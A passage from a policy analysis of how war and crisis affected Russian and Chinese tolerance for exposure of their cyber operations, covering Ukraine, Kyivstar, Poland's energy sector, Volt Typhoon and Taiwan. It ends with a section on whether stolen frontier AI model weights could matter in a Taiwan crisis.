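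A simple wiper is also a sensible choice because security companies usually publish an analysis of a new wiper within days, which leaves little reason to spend months on a better one. Shortage and deliberate choice probably both played a part, but mistakes by overworked hackers count as tolerance of exposure only if leaders had demanded the pace.

### What the attack counts can show

To measure the change, the CSIS study compared 47 incidents between 29 November 2021 and 9 May 2022, taken from Microsoft and Ukrainian government reports, with 28 Russian incidents against Ukraine from 2000 to 2020 in an academic dataset. It reported 75% more intrusions but a lower average severity, on a scale from 0 (no activity) to 10 (mass deaths). Even before the war, no Russian attack on Ukraine had scored above 5. The study found no statistically significant change in the targets or the overall type of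 campaign. The armed forces accounted for 11% of targets before the war and 8.5% in the newer sample.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret. An increase from 28 incidents in 21 years to 47 in less than six months would mean the yearly rate had risen about eightyfold. Some of that rise must come from closer monitoring and better reporting. More than half of the 162 days CSIS covered were also before the invasion, so the sample covers the crisis as much as the war.

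In CSIS's data, disruption made up 57% of the newer incidents and espionage 21%, whereas Russia had put more emphasis on espionage before the war. This shift casts some doubt on CSIS's conclusion that Russia's methods had not changed, and is roughly what one would expect from Mandiant's account.

The fall in average severity is consistent with Mandiant's finding that destructive attacks multiplied, because many minor incidents bring an average down. Severity is also a poor measure of a state's willingness to be caught. If security software blocks a wiper, the attack scores low, even though the attackers were just as likely to be noticed and blamed. CSIS could not say whether the decline in severity reflected Russian choices or Ukrainian defences.

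Bateman thinks Russia's cyber attacks may have contributed modestly to the initial invasion but did negligible damage afterwards, and that their number, impact and novelty fell sharply within weeks. Missiles and shells seem to have done far more damage than cyber attacks to almost every kind of target that both hit. By contrast, two NATO intelligence officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, wrote in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success to date in the war. Stoddart (2024), in *Russia’s Cyber Campaigns and the Ukraine War*, argues that blunting the cyber offensive may have been critical to the failure of Russia's initial aims, which implies that Ukraine stopped a serious threat.

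By the summer of 2022, Russian commanders probably knew that wipers would not win the war. They kept using them despite the smaller expected gain, which suggests that they had become more willing to be caught. But Russia probably also had less to lose from each attack, since the tools were cheap, the hackers could sometimes regain access, and the invasion had already brought heavy sanctions. Bateman adds that Russia gained little deniability from hacking Ukraine, which suggests that it had little deniability left.

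CSIS raises the possibility that Russia was saving its best malware in case the war grew to include the West, since missiles could achieve its aims in Ukraine. Nobody outside the Russian services can check this. If it is correct, the publicly observed wipers are a poor guide to how Russia treats its most valuable accesses.

### The return to espionage, and Kyivstar

By 2023 many of Russia's hackers had turned to work that depended on going unnoticed. RUSI's *Russia’s Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine’s Frontlines* describes how the GRU and the FSB, longstanding rivals, both moved from civilian targets towards soldiers' phones and computers. They wanted to read messages, locate Ukrainian positions and see the digital maps that Ukrainian commanders used. Dan Black, who wrote the commentary, also co-wrote Mandiant's account of the GRU's routine, so the two sources are not independent. But Dutch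 military intelligence, the MIVD, reached a similar view. Its annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), confirms that the Russian army has used hacked information about troop movements and soldiers' locations in its operations.

The change followed from the length of the war. Black thinks widespread sabotage belonged to the first year, when Russia still assumed the war would be short. An army fighting for the same few towns month after month gains more from an undetected source of intelligence than from disrupting a government office for a day. A Russian officer who secretly linked his device to a soldier's Signal account could keep receiving messages even after the soldier was killed or his phone destroyed. Black cites a deadly strike on Ukraine's 128th Mountain Assault Brigade in November 2023, which investigators traced to a soldier's compromised Signal account.

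Black calls this a relative shift, because Russia was still breaking into infrastructure that had no obvious intelligence value. The next month's attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, is an example of what Russia could do with such access. On 12 December 2023 hackers wiped much of the company's core network and cut off about 24 million subscribers, some of them for days. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside since at least May and had probably had full access since November. He was fairly sure they were from Sandworm. A group calling itself Solntsepyok claimed the attack.

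The Kyivstar attack is better evidence than the 2022 wipers that Russia would give up valuable access. According to Vitiuk, the hackers could have used that access to intercept text messages and locate phones, though Kyivstar said it had found no leak of customers' data. They used it to cause a few days of disruption, 21 months into the war, when they had no invasion timetable to meet.

The hackers may have given up less than it seems by exposing their access to Kyivstar. Black notes that phones at the front are unlikely to connect to ordinary mobile networks, so the Russian army would have learned less about Ukrainian soldiers from this access than the company's size suggests. The hackers may also have expected Kyivstar to find them soon. They stayed hidden for months and then did something that millions of people noticed the same morning. The Viasat attack followed the same pattern, but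 with a much shorter period of secrecy.

### How far restraint towards NATO held

After NotPetya, many experts expected wipers to spread beyond Ukraine again in 2022. Apart from the attack on Viasat, this largely did not happen, and Google saw no surge of attacks on critical infrastructure elsewhere. The way the GRU deployed its wipers may be part of the reason. NotPetya spread by itself between computers, whereas the GRU's wartime teams usually launched wipers from inside a network they already controlled. Speed is one reason to work this way, and fear of accidentally hitting a NATO country may be another. In this respect, the GRU was more careful after the invasion than before.

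Espionage against NATO countries increased. Google recorded over 300% more phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords or plant malware) against users there in 2022 than in 2020. But Google says a Belarusian group aligned with Russia was mainly responsible, so the figure is weak evidence of Moscow's own attitude. Later the FBI observed one GRU unit, 29155, scanning internet domains more than 14,000 times across at least 26 NATO members, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked GRU Unit 29155 targeted critical infrastructure globally*. Scanning for weaknesses is much less aggressive than sabotage, though the same unit had also defaced websites and published stolen data.

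A few attacks went further. In October 2022 Sandworm damaged logistics companies' systems in Ukraine and Poland and disguised the operation as a criminal ransomware attack known as Prestige, according to *Russian Sandworm group attacks energy company in Poland with DynoWiper*, by the Slovak security company ESET. ESET doesn't explain the disguise. Fear of NATO could be the reason, but Sandworm used the same disguise on the Ukrainian victims.

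Dutch military intelligence (the MIVD) then reported a more general change. Its director, Peter Reesink, said that Russia was "increasingly prepared to take risks" (The Star, *Russia is upping hybrid attacks against Europe, Dutch intelligence says*, 2025). The MIVD found that a Russian group had sabotaged the digital control system of a public service in 2024, the first such attack reported in the Netherlands (Dutch News, *Dutch military intelligence warns of growing Russian threats*, 2025). It also found a Russian operation against critical infrastructure that may have been preparation for sabotage.

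He may have meant the risk of conflict with the West more than the risk of being identified. A year later, the MIVD reported that Russian physical and digital sabotage in Europe had peaked in the summer of 2024 and then declined for reasons it did not know. It had seen a cautious increase in preparations since the summer of 2025. This looks more like activity that Moscow can increase or reduce than a steady loss of restraint.

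Russia had also become better at hiding its part in sabotage. European governments had expelled many Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, so the Russian services built networks of coordinators, facilitators and low-level agents. The MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, says this makes Russia's involvement easier to conceal. The expulsions partly explain the use of intermediaries, but a government that didn't mind being identified would not need so many. In NATO countries, Russia seems to have become more willing to do damage while still trying to avoid clear attribution.

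The MIVD also says that Russia uses methods just below the threshold of open military conflict, and that a conventional war with NATO is almost out of the question while Russia is fighting in Ukraine. This supports the argument that a state already at war has reason to avoid making another enemy. Russia could still carry out a good deal of sabotage without starting a war with NATO.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

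On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, likens the attacks to deliberate arson.

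The immediate harm was small. The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. At the large plant, the attackers had spent a long time inside the network and stolen sensitive information, but security software blocked their wiper when they tried to run it. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that they had also attacked a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They briefly shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system there, but the heating stayed on. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in.

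CERT Polska says the attack on the large plant failed to achieve its intended effect, so these results are not evidence of restraint. Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper* quotes Polish authorities as saying that a successful attack could have cut off power to 500,000 people. CERT Polska, however, refers to heat at the plant, so the exact danger is unclear. Losing either power or heat would have been serious in that weather.

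Polish officials blamed Russia, but investigators disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* bases its attribution on the servers and hijacked routers the attackers used, which largely matched the infrastructure of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Analysts link that group to the FSB's Center 16, according to The Hacker News (2026). ESET instead blames Sandworm, with medium confidence, because the attackers' methods closely resembled those in an attack on Ukraine that it attributes to Sandworm with high confidence.

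CERT Polska also analyzed the malware and found some similarities to Sandworm's tools, but thought them too general to show whether Sandworm took part. Its case for Static Tundra is somewhat stronger than ESET's case for Sandworm, because the same infrastructure appeared in the initial break-ins, the data theft and the deployment of the wiper. ESET compared tools and habits, which another group can copy. Both attributions could be right if the two services worked together. Black had noted closer alignment between them in Ukraine, but nobody has published evidence that they cooperated in this attack.

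The disagreement matters because the two groups have different records. If Sandworm was responsible, a group with a long history of sabotage had extended it to a NATO member's energy supply. If it was Static Tundra, an FSB unit known for quietly infiltrating energy companies had turned to sabotage. No earlier destructive attack has been publicly attributed to that unit.

In either case the attackers took some care to hide their identity, working through hijacked routers and the Tor anonymity network. But they did nothing to hide their main wiper from antivirus software, which stopped it at the large plant. An attacker who has spent months getting into position has no reason to want to be detected seconds before doing the damage. The failure to hide the wiper looks like carelessness or overconfidence about the defences, and it shouldn't count as a sign that Russia was willing to be caught.

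The attack may be an exception or the start of a new pattern. TechNadu's *Poland Cyberattacks Surged in 2025, Suspected Pro-Russian Actors Targeted Critical Infrastructure* reports that it was believed to be unprecedented among NATO and EU members. Channel Post MEA's *ESET Identifies New Data‑Wiping Malware ‘DynoWiper’ Targeting Polish Energy Company* reports that in 2025 ESET investigated more than ten destructive incidents that it attributed to Sandworm, almost all in Ukraine. After nearly four years of war, Russian hackers still usually held back when a target was in a NATO country.

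### The GRU, the FSB and the SVR

The GRU changed most, though mainly inside Ukraine and only in how it behaved after an attack. Before an attack, it remained as careful as its skill and deadlines allowed. Afterwards, it gave up access to compromised networks more readily and put less effort into its cover stories. The case for a real increase in its tolerance for being caught rests on those two changes, because it was already willing to cause obvious damage before the invasion.

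The SVR is a useful contrast because it was fighting the same war under the same sanctions. Before the invasion, it had used a compromised update from the software company SolarWinds to spy on many organisations for most of 2020 without the NSA or Microsoft noticing. In the first half of 2023, its hackers worked faster and concentrated more on Ukraine. The additional operations increased their chances of being discovered, but *Backchannel Diplomacy* (Jenkins, Atkins and Black, 2023) found that they also changed their tools substantially, probably in part to hinder forensic analysis.

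The SVR's hackers may have become even more patient. In 2025 Google described a slow campaign to get into the email accounts of academics and critics of Russia, including the British analyst Keir Giles. Google thought the hackers might be connected to the SVR, CyberScoop reported. The SVR has not changed as the GRU did, which suggests that war or sanctions alone do not make states careless about exposure. The two agencies seem to differ because the SVR mostly spies, while the GRU also carries out destructive attacks.

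Publicly exposing an espionage group doesn't necessarily stop it either. In May 2025 the Dutch services exposed a Russian group they call Laundry Bear, and the MIVD says it has remained active. The Dutch had not publicly identified its parent service, so the case can't be used to compare the three services. It suggests only that Russia didn't consider exposure damaging enough to give up the campaign, which would probably have been true before the war as well.

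The FSB is the hardest agency to judge. One of its groups, Turla, infected selected Ukrainian users in 2022 with malware that ordinary criminals also used, which would have helped to disguise the operation. Another, Coldriver, which Britain later attributed to the FSB, leaked the stolen emails of prominent Brexit supporters that year, the first time Google had seen it publish stolen material. The FSB's Center 16 was also trying to steal Ukrainian soldiers' Signal messages, which required secrecy. On this evidence, the FSB became more willing to let some of its operations become public but continued to spy covertly. Any conclusion about whether it also became willing to commit sabotage in a NATO country depends almost entirely on who attacked Poland.

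## Chinese operations around Taiwan in crises short of war

China's recent confrontations over Taiwan help show how a crisis by itself changes a state's willingness to be caught, because none of them has led to fighting. They are a better test than Russia's wiper attacks of January 2022, which came when Russia was about to invade Ukraine and so may show only how a state prepares for a war it has already chosen. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as its own territory and threatens to use force if it cannot gain control of the island by other means. The United States arms Taiwan but has traditionally refused to say whether it would fight for it.

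### The crisis over Nancy Pelosi's visit

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei. China suspended talks with the United States on several subjects and held military exercises around the island, firing nearly a dozen missiles. CFR's *What Are the Implications of the Cyber Dimension of the China-Taiwan Crisis?* reports that somebody also launched distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, flooding the websites of the president's office, the foreign and defence ministries and Taiwan's main airport with traffic so that nobody else could reach them. Hackers also put the message "Warmonger Pelosi, get out of Taiwan!" on television screens in 7-Eleven shops.

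Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, said that the volume of attack traffic on government sites on 2 August was 23 times the previous daily record. The damage was modest, with the president's website down for about 20 minutes. Lonergan and Mueller thought it unclear whether the Chinese government was responsible even indirectly, because anyone with a grievance can rent the computers needed for a DDoS attack.

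They suggested several reasons why China did not do more. Missiles show resolve better than hacking does. Small attacks might even have been a sign of restraint, because they let Beijing be seen to act without making the crisis worse. China may also have been reluctant to use up accesses that it needed for espionage or might need in a war. Axelrod and Iliev make the same argument for saving an access until the stakes are higher.

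That last explanation is plausible, but the attacks are poor evidence for it. A DDoS attack hits a public website from outside and uses up no access, so in Axelrod and Iliev's model it is worth doing at almost any stakes. The surge is therefore a poor guide to how high the stakes would have to be before China used up an access it valued. No one outside the Chinese services knows which accesses China held that August. It may have been saving good ones, had few useful ones, or thought that a blackout in Taipei would provoke the United States.

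China's behaviour also looked similar to its past operations. Lonergan and Mueller cite a dataset of state-sponsored operations from 2000 to 2020 that contains thirteen between China and Taiwan. China started twelve, eight for espionage and four for disruption, and none caused physical damage. The crisis may have changed Chinese espionage more than sabotage. John Hultquist of Mandiant expected Chinese spies to go into "overdrive" to find out what Taiwan and the United States would do next, but this was a forecast, and outsiders would have detected little of any successful spying.

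The August 2022 crisis may not have been very acute. Beijing chose the timing and size of its exercises, and may never have thought that war was close. The episode is therefore better evidence of what China does when it wants to show anger than of what it would do if it expected to fight.

A dispute with Japan in November 2025 looks similar. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, a designation that can serve as a legal basis for military action. China used aggressive rhetoric in response, cancelled flights and cultural exchanges, and again banned Japanese seafood, according to the annual threat assessment from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2026). The assessment lists no cyber operation among these first measures, though a list of public punishments would probably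 not include spying.

### Counting attacks on Taiwan

Taiwan's published figures seem to show constant and growing Chinese aggression. Its National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, said government networks faced an average of 2.4 million attacks a day in 2024, about twice as many as in 2023. For 2025 it reported 2.63 million attacks a day on key infrastructure "from hospitals to banks", a rise of 6% (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

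The two figures do not belong in a single series. A rise from 2.4 million to 2.63 million would be almost 10%, but a rise of 6% implies that the earlier figure was nearer 2.5 million. The bureau seems to have counted attacks on different sets of networks.

An average of 2.63 million a day is about 30 every second. Most of these must be automated probes, which security systems block and log without anyone noticing. The dataset that Lonergan and Mueller used has twelve Chinese operations against Taiwan in 21 years, because it counts whole campaigns that became publicly known. Both counts are legitimate, but neither measures willingness to be caught. A probe from a rented server reveals almost nothing about its owner, who loses very little if the victim notices it. The bureau's totals also depend on its judgement of which probes come from China, which outsiders cannot check.

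The timing of attacks is more relevant to the effect of a crisis. The bureau said that some of the hacking in 2025 coincided with military drills. It counted 40 "joint combat readiness patrols", in which Chinese aircraft and ships approach the island together, and reported that cyberattacks increased during 23 of them (58%). If attacks rose and fell for reasons unrelated to the patrols, one might expect an increase during about half of them, so the link is weak on these numbers.

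Political events may explain some of the overlap, since a speech by Taiwan's president might prompt both a patrol and a wave of hacking even if nobody coordinated them. FDD's *China Wants To Switch Off Taiwan’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says China has increasingly targeted Taiwan's health care and energy systems, particularly during major political events.

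In its report on 2024, Taiwan's National Security Bureau described DDoS attacks on transport companies and banks during Chinese drills, similar to the activity in August 2022. Conspicuous activity does seem to increase when tensions rise, but China can carry out most of the activity that Taiwan has linked to drills without losing valuable access.

### The AI-assisted intrusion of July 2026

A more serious intrusion became known in the summer of 2026. Hackers had broken into Taiwanese government systems with the help of AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs detected the attack in July and began sending warnings on the 20th, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The ministry publicly confirmed the attack on 13 August, the day after the Israeli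 company Dream published its findings and the Financial Times identified the victim as Taiwan.

The Financial Times reported that the hackers took over at least 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Blanchard and Satter say the agents scanned the nuclear agency for vulnerabilities, which is less serious than breaking in. The part of the operation that Dream described took four days.

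The attribution to China is weak. Dream did not name a group, but noted that messages connected with the operation were in simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not. Singapore also uses it, and an impostor could plant it as easily as the Spanish slang in Careto. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. The Taiwanese ministry said it had fully investigated the source of the attack, but would say only that the source was overseas. Taiwan regularly accuses China of hacking, so the ministry may have lacked enough proof to accuse it here, or may have known who was responsible and chosen not to say.

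If the Chinese state was behind the operation, someone failed to secure it properly. Dream said it had recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace" and used it to reconstruct the campaign. Even a service willing to be identified would have no reason to leave its working files where a security company could find them, so carelessness by a contractor is at least as likely an explanation. CFR's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* describes the network of private contractors, universities and technology companies that supports China's military and intelligence hackers.

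A government that uses AI agents still has to decide how much to risk, but the agents may change what it decides. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* quotes the security researcher Cris Thomas as saying that there was "still a human in there somewhere", since somebody had to choose the target. The Taiwanese ministry said that agents make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to carry out on a large scale. A state that can replace lost accesses quickly has less reason to save them, so it might start using them when less is at stake, whether or not there is a crisis. None of the reports links the July intrusion to a military exercise or a political event, so it isn't evidence that a crisis made China less cautious.

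### Volt Typhoon

China has taken far more care with network access that it might need in a war. In May 2023 Microsoft revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical infrastructure in the United States since mid-2021. Some victims were on Guam, an American island in the Pacific whose bases would matter in any defence of Taiwan. In February 2024 the main US cyber agencies and the FBI said they had confirmed intrusions into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

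The agencies concluded with high confidence that this was pre-positioning. The targets did not fit ordinary espionage, since a water company has few secrets a foreign government would want, and the hackers were getting into position to reach the equipment that controls physical machinery. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, the intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment described a campaign "to preposition access on critical infrastructure for attacks during crisis or conflict".

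The case is strong, but it rests on inference from the hackers' behaviour. No Chinese order has become public, and nobody has publicly shown that Volt Typhoon damaged anything. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China, excerpted by Small Wars Journal (2025), lists Volt Typhoon among "cyberespionage campaigns" but says they demonstrated an ability to disrupt the US military in a conflict. Espionage and preparation for disruption are hard to tell apart because the same access can serve both.

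The hackers worked hard to avoid detection. They used software already on their victims' machines, logged in through real employees' accounts and routed their traffic through hijacked American home and office routers. The US agencies said that in some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside the victim's working hours. Most of these precautions helped the hackers keep their access, because a water company would remove any intruder it found, whatever the nationality. They therefore show that China wanted to stay in these networks, but are much weaker evidence that it feared being blamed.

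Chinese military writing recommends preparing cyberattacks carefully and in secret. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham 2020) quotes a PLA text saying that reconnaissance for an attack needs far more secrecy and concealment than ordinary network espionage. The same text discusses making an operation look like somebody else's work. Another PLA book says that a cyberattack with significant effects requires ample preparation and cannot be decided on as the situation requires. Anyone who follows this advice has to do most of the work in peacetime and then protect it, perhaps for years.

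Yuh-Jye Lee, an adviser to Taiwan's National Security Council, told a conference in Munich that operations like Volt Typhoon might also be tests of how to paralyse infrastructure. Temple-Raston's *China may be rehearsing a digital siege, Taiwan warns* connects his remarks with leaked documents that allegedly describe "Expedition Cloud", a secret platform on which Chinese teams practise against replicas of other countries' power grids, transport systems and communications networks. If the documents are genuine, China can rehearse without disturbing its access to the real networks, which would make that access easier to keep for later use. But building an accurate replica takes detailed knowledge of the original, and some of that knowledge probably comes from earlier intrusions.

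The campaign continued after it was publicly exposed. In December 2023 the FBI, acting under a court order, removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers, and security researchers later saw the hackers trying to rebuild the network. ODNI said in March 2026 that China was still pre-positioning for attacks on the United States. Beijing apparently thought the access was worth the embarrassment even without an acute crisis.

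The embarrassment may have done China little harm. *The Cost of Silence on China's Cyber Aggression* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how reporters revealed in October 2025 that Chinese-backed hackers had spent a long time inside F5, which supplies security products to American government agencies and most of the largest US companies. President Trump met Xi Jinping a few weeks later and appears to have said nothing in public about it. CNAS argues that several presidents have stayed silent in this way, and that doing so risks emboldening China. This is hard to prove, because China might have carried on regardless. But if exposure already does China little harm in peacetime, a crisis cannot reduce that harm much, and the argument that conflict removes the penalty would apply to China less than to Russia.

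### What Chinese officials reportedly said in Geneva

China denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon. Its foreign ministry called the first accusations a disinformation campaign by the United States and its closest intelligence allies. In 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group, and that American agencies had invented its link to China to win larger budgets. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, the Chinese government does not officially admit that its armed forces can carry out offensive cyber operations.

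In April 2025, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had privately come close to admitting responsibility for the intrusions. At a meeting with American officials in Geneva in December 2024, a senior cyber official from the Chinese foreign ministry reportedly linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. His remarks were indirect and did not say that China was responsible, but some of the Americans took them as confirmation that it was, and as a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan. The Chinese embassy responded by accusing the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China.

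This account should carry limited weight. It comes from anonymous American officials, neither government has published a record of the meeting, and the key point is the Americans' interpretation of an ambiguous remark. A diplomat who blamed American policy on Taiwan for tension in cyberspace might have been repeating a standard complaint.

If the Americans understood him correctly, China hinted at its responsibility to the victim while denying it to everyone else. This would be the kind of private acknowledgement that Poznansky and Perkoski describe. It would have made sense for China by the end of 2024, because the United States had known about the campaign for at least 19 months. A hint gave away little, and China could still use the intrusions as a threat. A 2016 article by an expert at a Chinese military academy discusses "cyber deterrence" that depends on access gained in peacetime,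 but a threat deters only if the other side knows about it.

China more likely tried to keep the intruders hidden than wanted the Americans to find them. The intruders hid carefully for five years, and the threat weakens each time a victim closes off one of their accesses. When the secrecy failed, China probably got what political use it could from the discovery.

### If Beijing thought war was imminent

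The American intelligence agencies expect China's cyber operations to change sharply once it believes it is about to fight the United States. Their 2025 assessment said that Beijing "could consider aggressive cyber operations" against American infrastructure and military assets in that case. The aim would be to keep the United States out of the war by slowing its decisions, frightening its public and hindering the movement of its forces.

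The wording has become more cautious. In 2023 the agencies wrote that Beijing "almost certainly would consider" such attacks. The cyber and Taiwan sections of the 2026 assessment do not repeat that sentence. Instead, ODNI predicts that the United States would probably face "significant but recoverable disruptions to its transportation sector from Chinese cyber attacks" if it intervened in a war over Taiwan. This describes the likely results of an attack but not when Beijing would order one.

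It is unclear whether the agencies have changed their minds. The 2026 assessment also says that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the assessment does not explain its reasoning. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) criticizes it for hedging on specific cyber operations now under way and on the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis. Washington was trying to improve relations with Beijing when the assessment appeared, which may have influenced the drafting. Even the strongest version said only that China would "consider" an attack.

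Chinese sources give some support to the idea of an early attack. Lyu Jinghua, a retired PLA colonel, and Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote in a Chinese military journal that cyberspace would be one of the first places where a Sino-American conflict began, because cyber weapons are most useful early. According to a 2017 textbook from China's National Defense University, fighting in cyberspace occurs in peacetime and intensifies when war is imminent.

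Pusztaszeri and Harding, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, go further and argue that China sees no hard line between peace and conflict. If so, a crisis would bring more of what China already does rather than a new policy. China's spying and nuisance attacks so far fit this fairly well. It is unclear whether the same is true of large-scale sabotage, because China is not known to have carried out any against Taiwan or the United States.

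### When a discovery makes the crisis worse

Access that China gained in peacetime could cause trouble if the United States discovered it during a crisis. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that the victim often can't tell whether an intruder is there to spy or to prepare an attack. An intruder can also switch from spying to sabotage without doing anything the victim would notice, so a promise that the intrusion is only espionage would do little to reassure the victim. Discovery is also more likely in a crisis because defenders search harder.

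They describe several ways a discovery might then lead to force. Leaders might fear losing a military system they need and decide to use it while it still works. They might take the intrusion as proof that the other side has already chosen war. Surprise could make them angry, and anger tends to make people accept more risk. The specialists who know that such intrusions are routine may not be present when leaders decide.

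Intrusions during a crisis have alarmed American officials before. In 1998, when tension with Iraq was high, intruders got into the US military's logistics and communications networks, and a general on the Joint Staff worried that they could interfere with a deployment. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

Chinese military texts show less concern that cyber espionage could cause escalation. One from 2013 says that a spy can turn surveillance into an attack by pressing a key, but that cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to cause a crisis or a war. Buchanan and Cunningham found no evidence that the PLA had procedures for managing the risk of escalation, and think it unlikely that the foreign ministry could veto an operation. If Chinese leaders underestimate this risk, they may accept a higher chance of detection in a crisis than they otherwise would.

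Several scholars think the danger of escalation is exaggerated. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, argues from past incidents that states do not automatically assume the worst when someone hacks them. In one American survey, people were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Lonergan and Mueller see little evidence that cyber operations lead to escalation, and in August 2022 they thought the Taiwan crisis was following the same pattern. Leaders might also take an intrusion very seriously but hold back because they do not want a war or do not expect to win one.

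Buchanan and Cunningham accept that their evidence could support these critics, and call their findings tentative. They mainly reply that most of the reassuring evidence does not come from a military crisis between great powers, and that China's past restraint may have reflected a military weakness that is now disappearing. The August 2022 crisis does not settle the argument either, because neither side is known to have discovered a dangerous intrusion during it.

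Volt Typhoon, which became public after Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, is closer to what they had in mind. The United States found what it believed to be preparations for attacks on its own infrastructure, and responded with public warnings, a court order and a complaint to Chinese diplomats. That response supports the critics. But American officials had months to investigate and no reason to think an attack was imminent, whereas the danger Buchanan and Cunningham describe depends on leaders having too little time to find out what an intruder is doing. When they wrote, the United States and China had a general defence hotline but no crisis line for cyber incidents.

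## Whether stolen AI model weights could look decisive in a Taiwan crisis

Stealing model weights would give China a capability of its own, whereas its intrusions into American infrastructure gave it a chance to disrupt something later. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the relevant quantity is s, the gain from using an access now. Here the access is to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. China would still face consequences if it were identified, but those are separate from the size of the gain.

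A stolen model would be decisive if it changed the outcome of the crisis, did so in time, and made more difference than China's alternatives. A model that slightly improved the PLA's supply planning would be useful without changing which side gave way. One that took three years to transform Chinese science would come too late to affect a blockade that ended in three months. And if a Chinese model could do nearly the same work, the stolen one would add little.

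An AI model can look decisive to leaders even if it isn't, because they act on forecasts, and a forecast of the model's effect on a Taiwan crisis would be unusually hard to check. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, points out that outsiders could not try Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

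### What a frontier model adds

The best evidence that frontier models give a real advantage comes from hacking. Lohn says China had only limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this is changing, partly because the leading models have begun to help attackers. In 2025 the company XBow topped a ranking of people and firms that earn rewards for reporting software flaws. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) transcribes a June hearing at which Representative Andy Ogles described a model too dangerous to release. Its developer had shared it with about 50 large companies so that they could fix their software first. Later that month, American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies jointly warned that advanced models might overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months (NTD,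 *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, 2026).

In a Taiwan crisis, such a model might quickly find ways into networks that China had failed to enter in peacetime, or replace access it had lost. But more break-ins do not necessarily win wars, as Russia's attack on Viasat showed. Lohn himself calls the danger that AI will greatly improve Chinese hacking "more hypothetical than realized". In one case he describes, a Chinese attacker linked about twenty AI models and used them against real organisations. The tools and techniques were ordinary, but the models gave the attacker an advantage because they could keep trying different approaches.

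There is less evidence about fighting. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites research that found dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The contracts show that the PLA wants this technology, but not that it has made the PLA much more capable.

The largest possible gain from stolen weights is in research, but it would probably be the slowest to arrive. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes a view common among AI researchers and company heads that AI could speed up AI research in a self-reinforcing cycle. If they are right, joining that process a few months earlier could matter enormously, but the research would still have to produce something the PLA could use before the crisis ended.

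### How far behind China is

Published estimates of China's lag mostly fall between four and eight months, but they measure different things:

- Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also makes podcasts about AI. Just Security gives an average lag of about seven months since 2023.
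- CAISI, an American government testing centre, examined one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It placed the model close to GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier, although in mathematics it nearly matched the best American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI sees the gap widening, and adds that the centre probably has a political agenda.
- Britain's AI Security Institute looked at leading Chinese open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. It put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster.
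- Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores. The best Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May, as The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports. Nobody can turn this into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.
- In September 2026 an American developer reported that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was five months older. The comparison appears in a November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's China committee.

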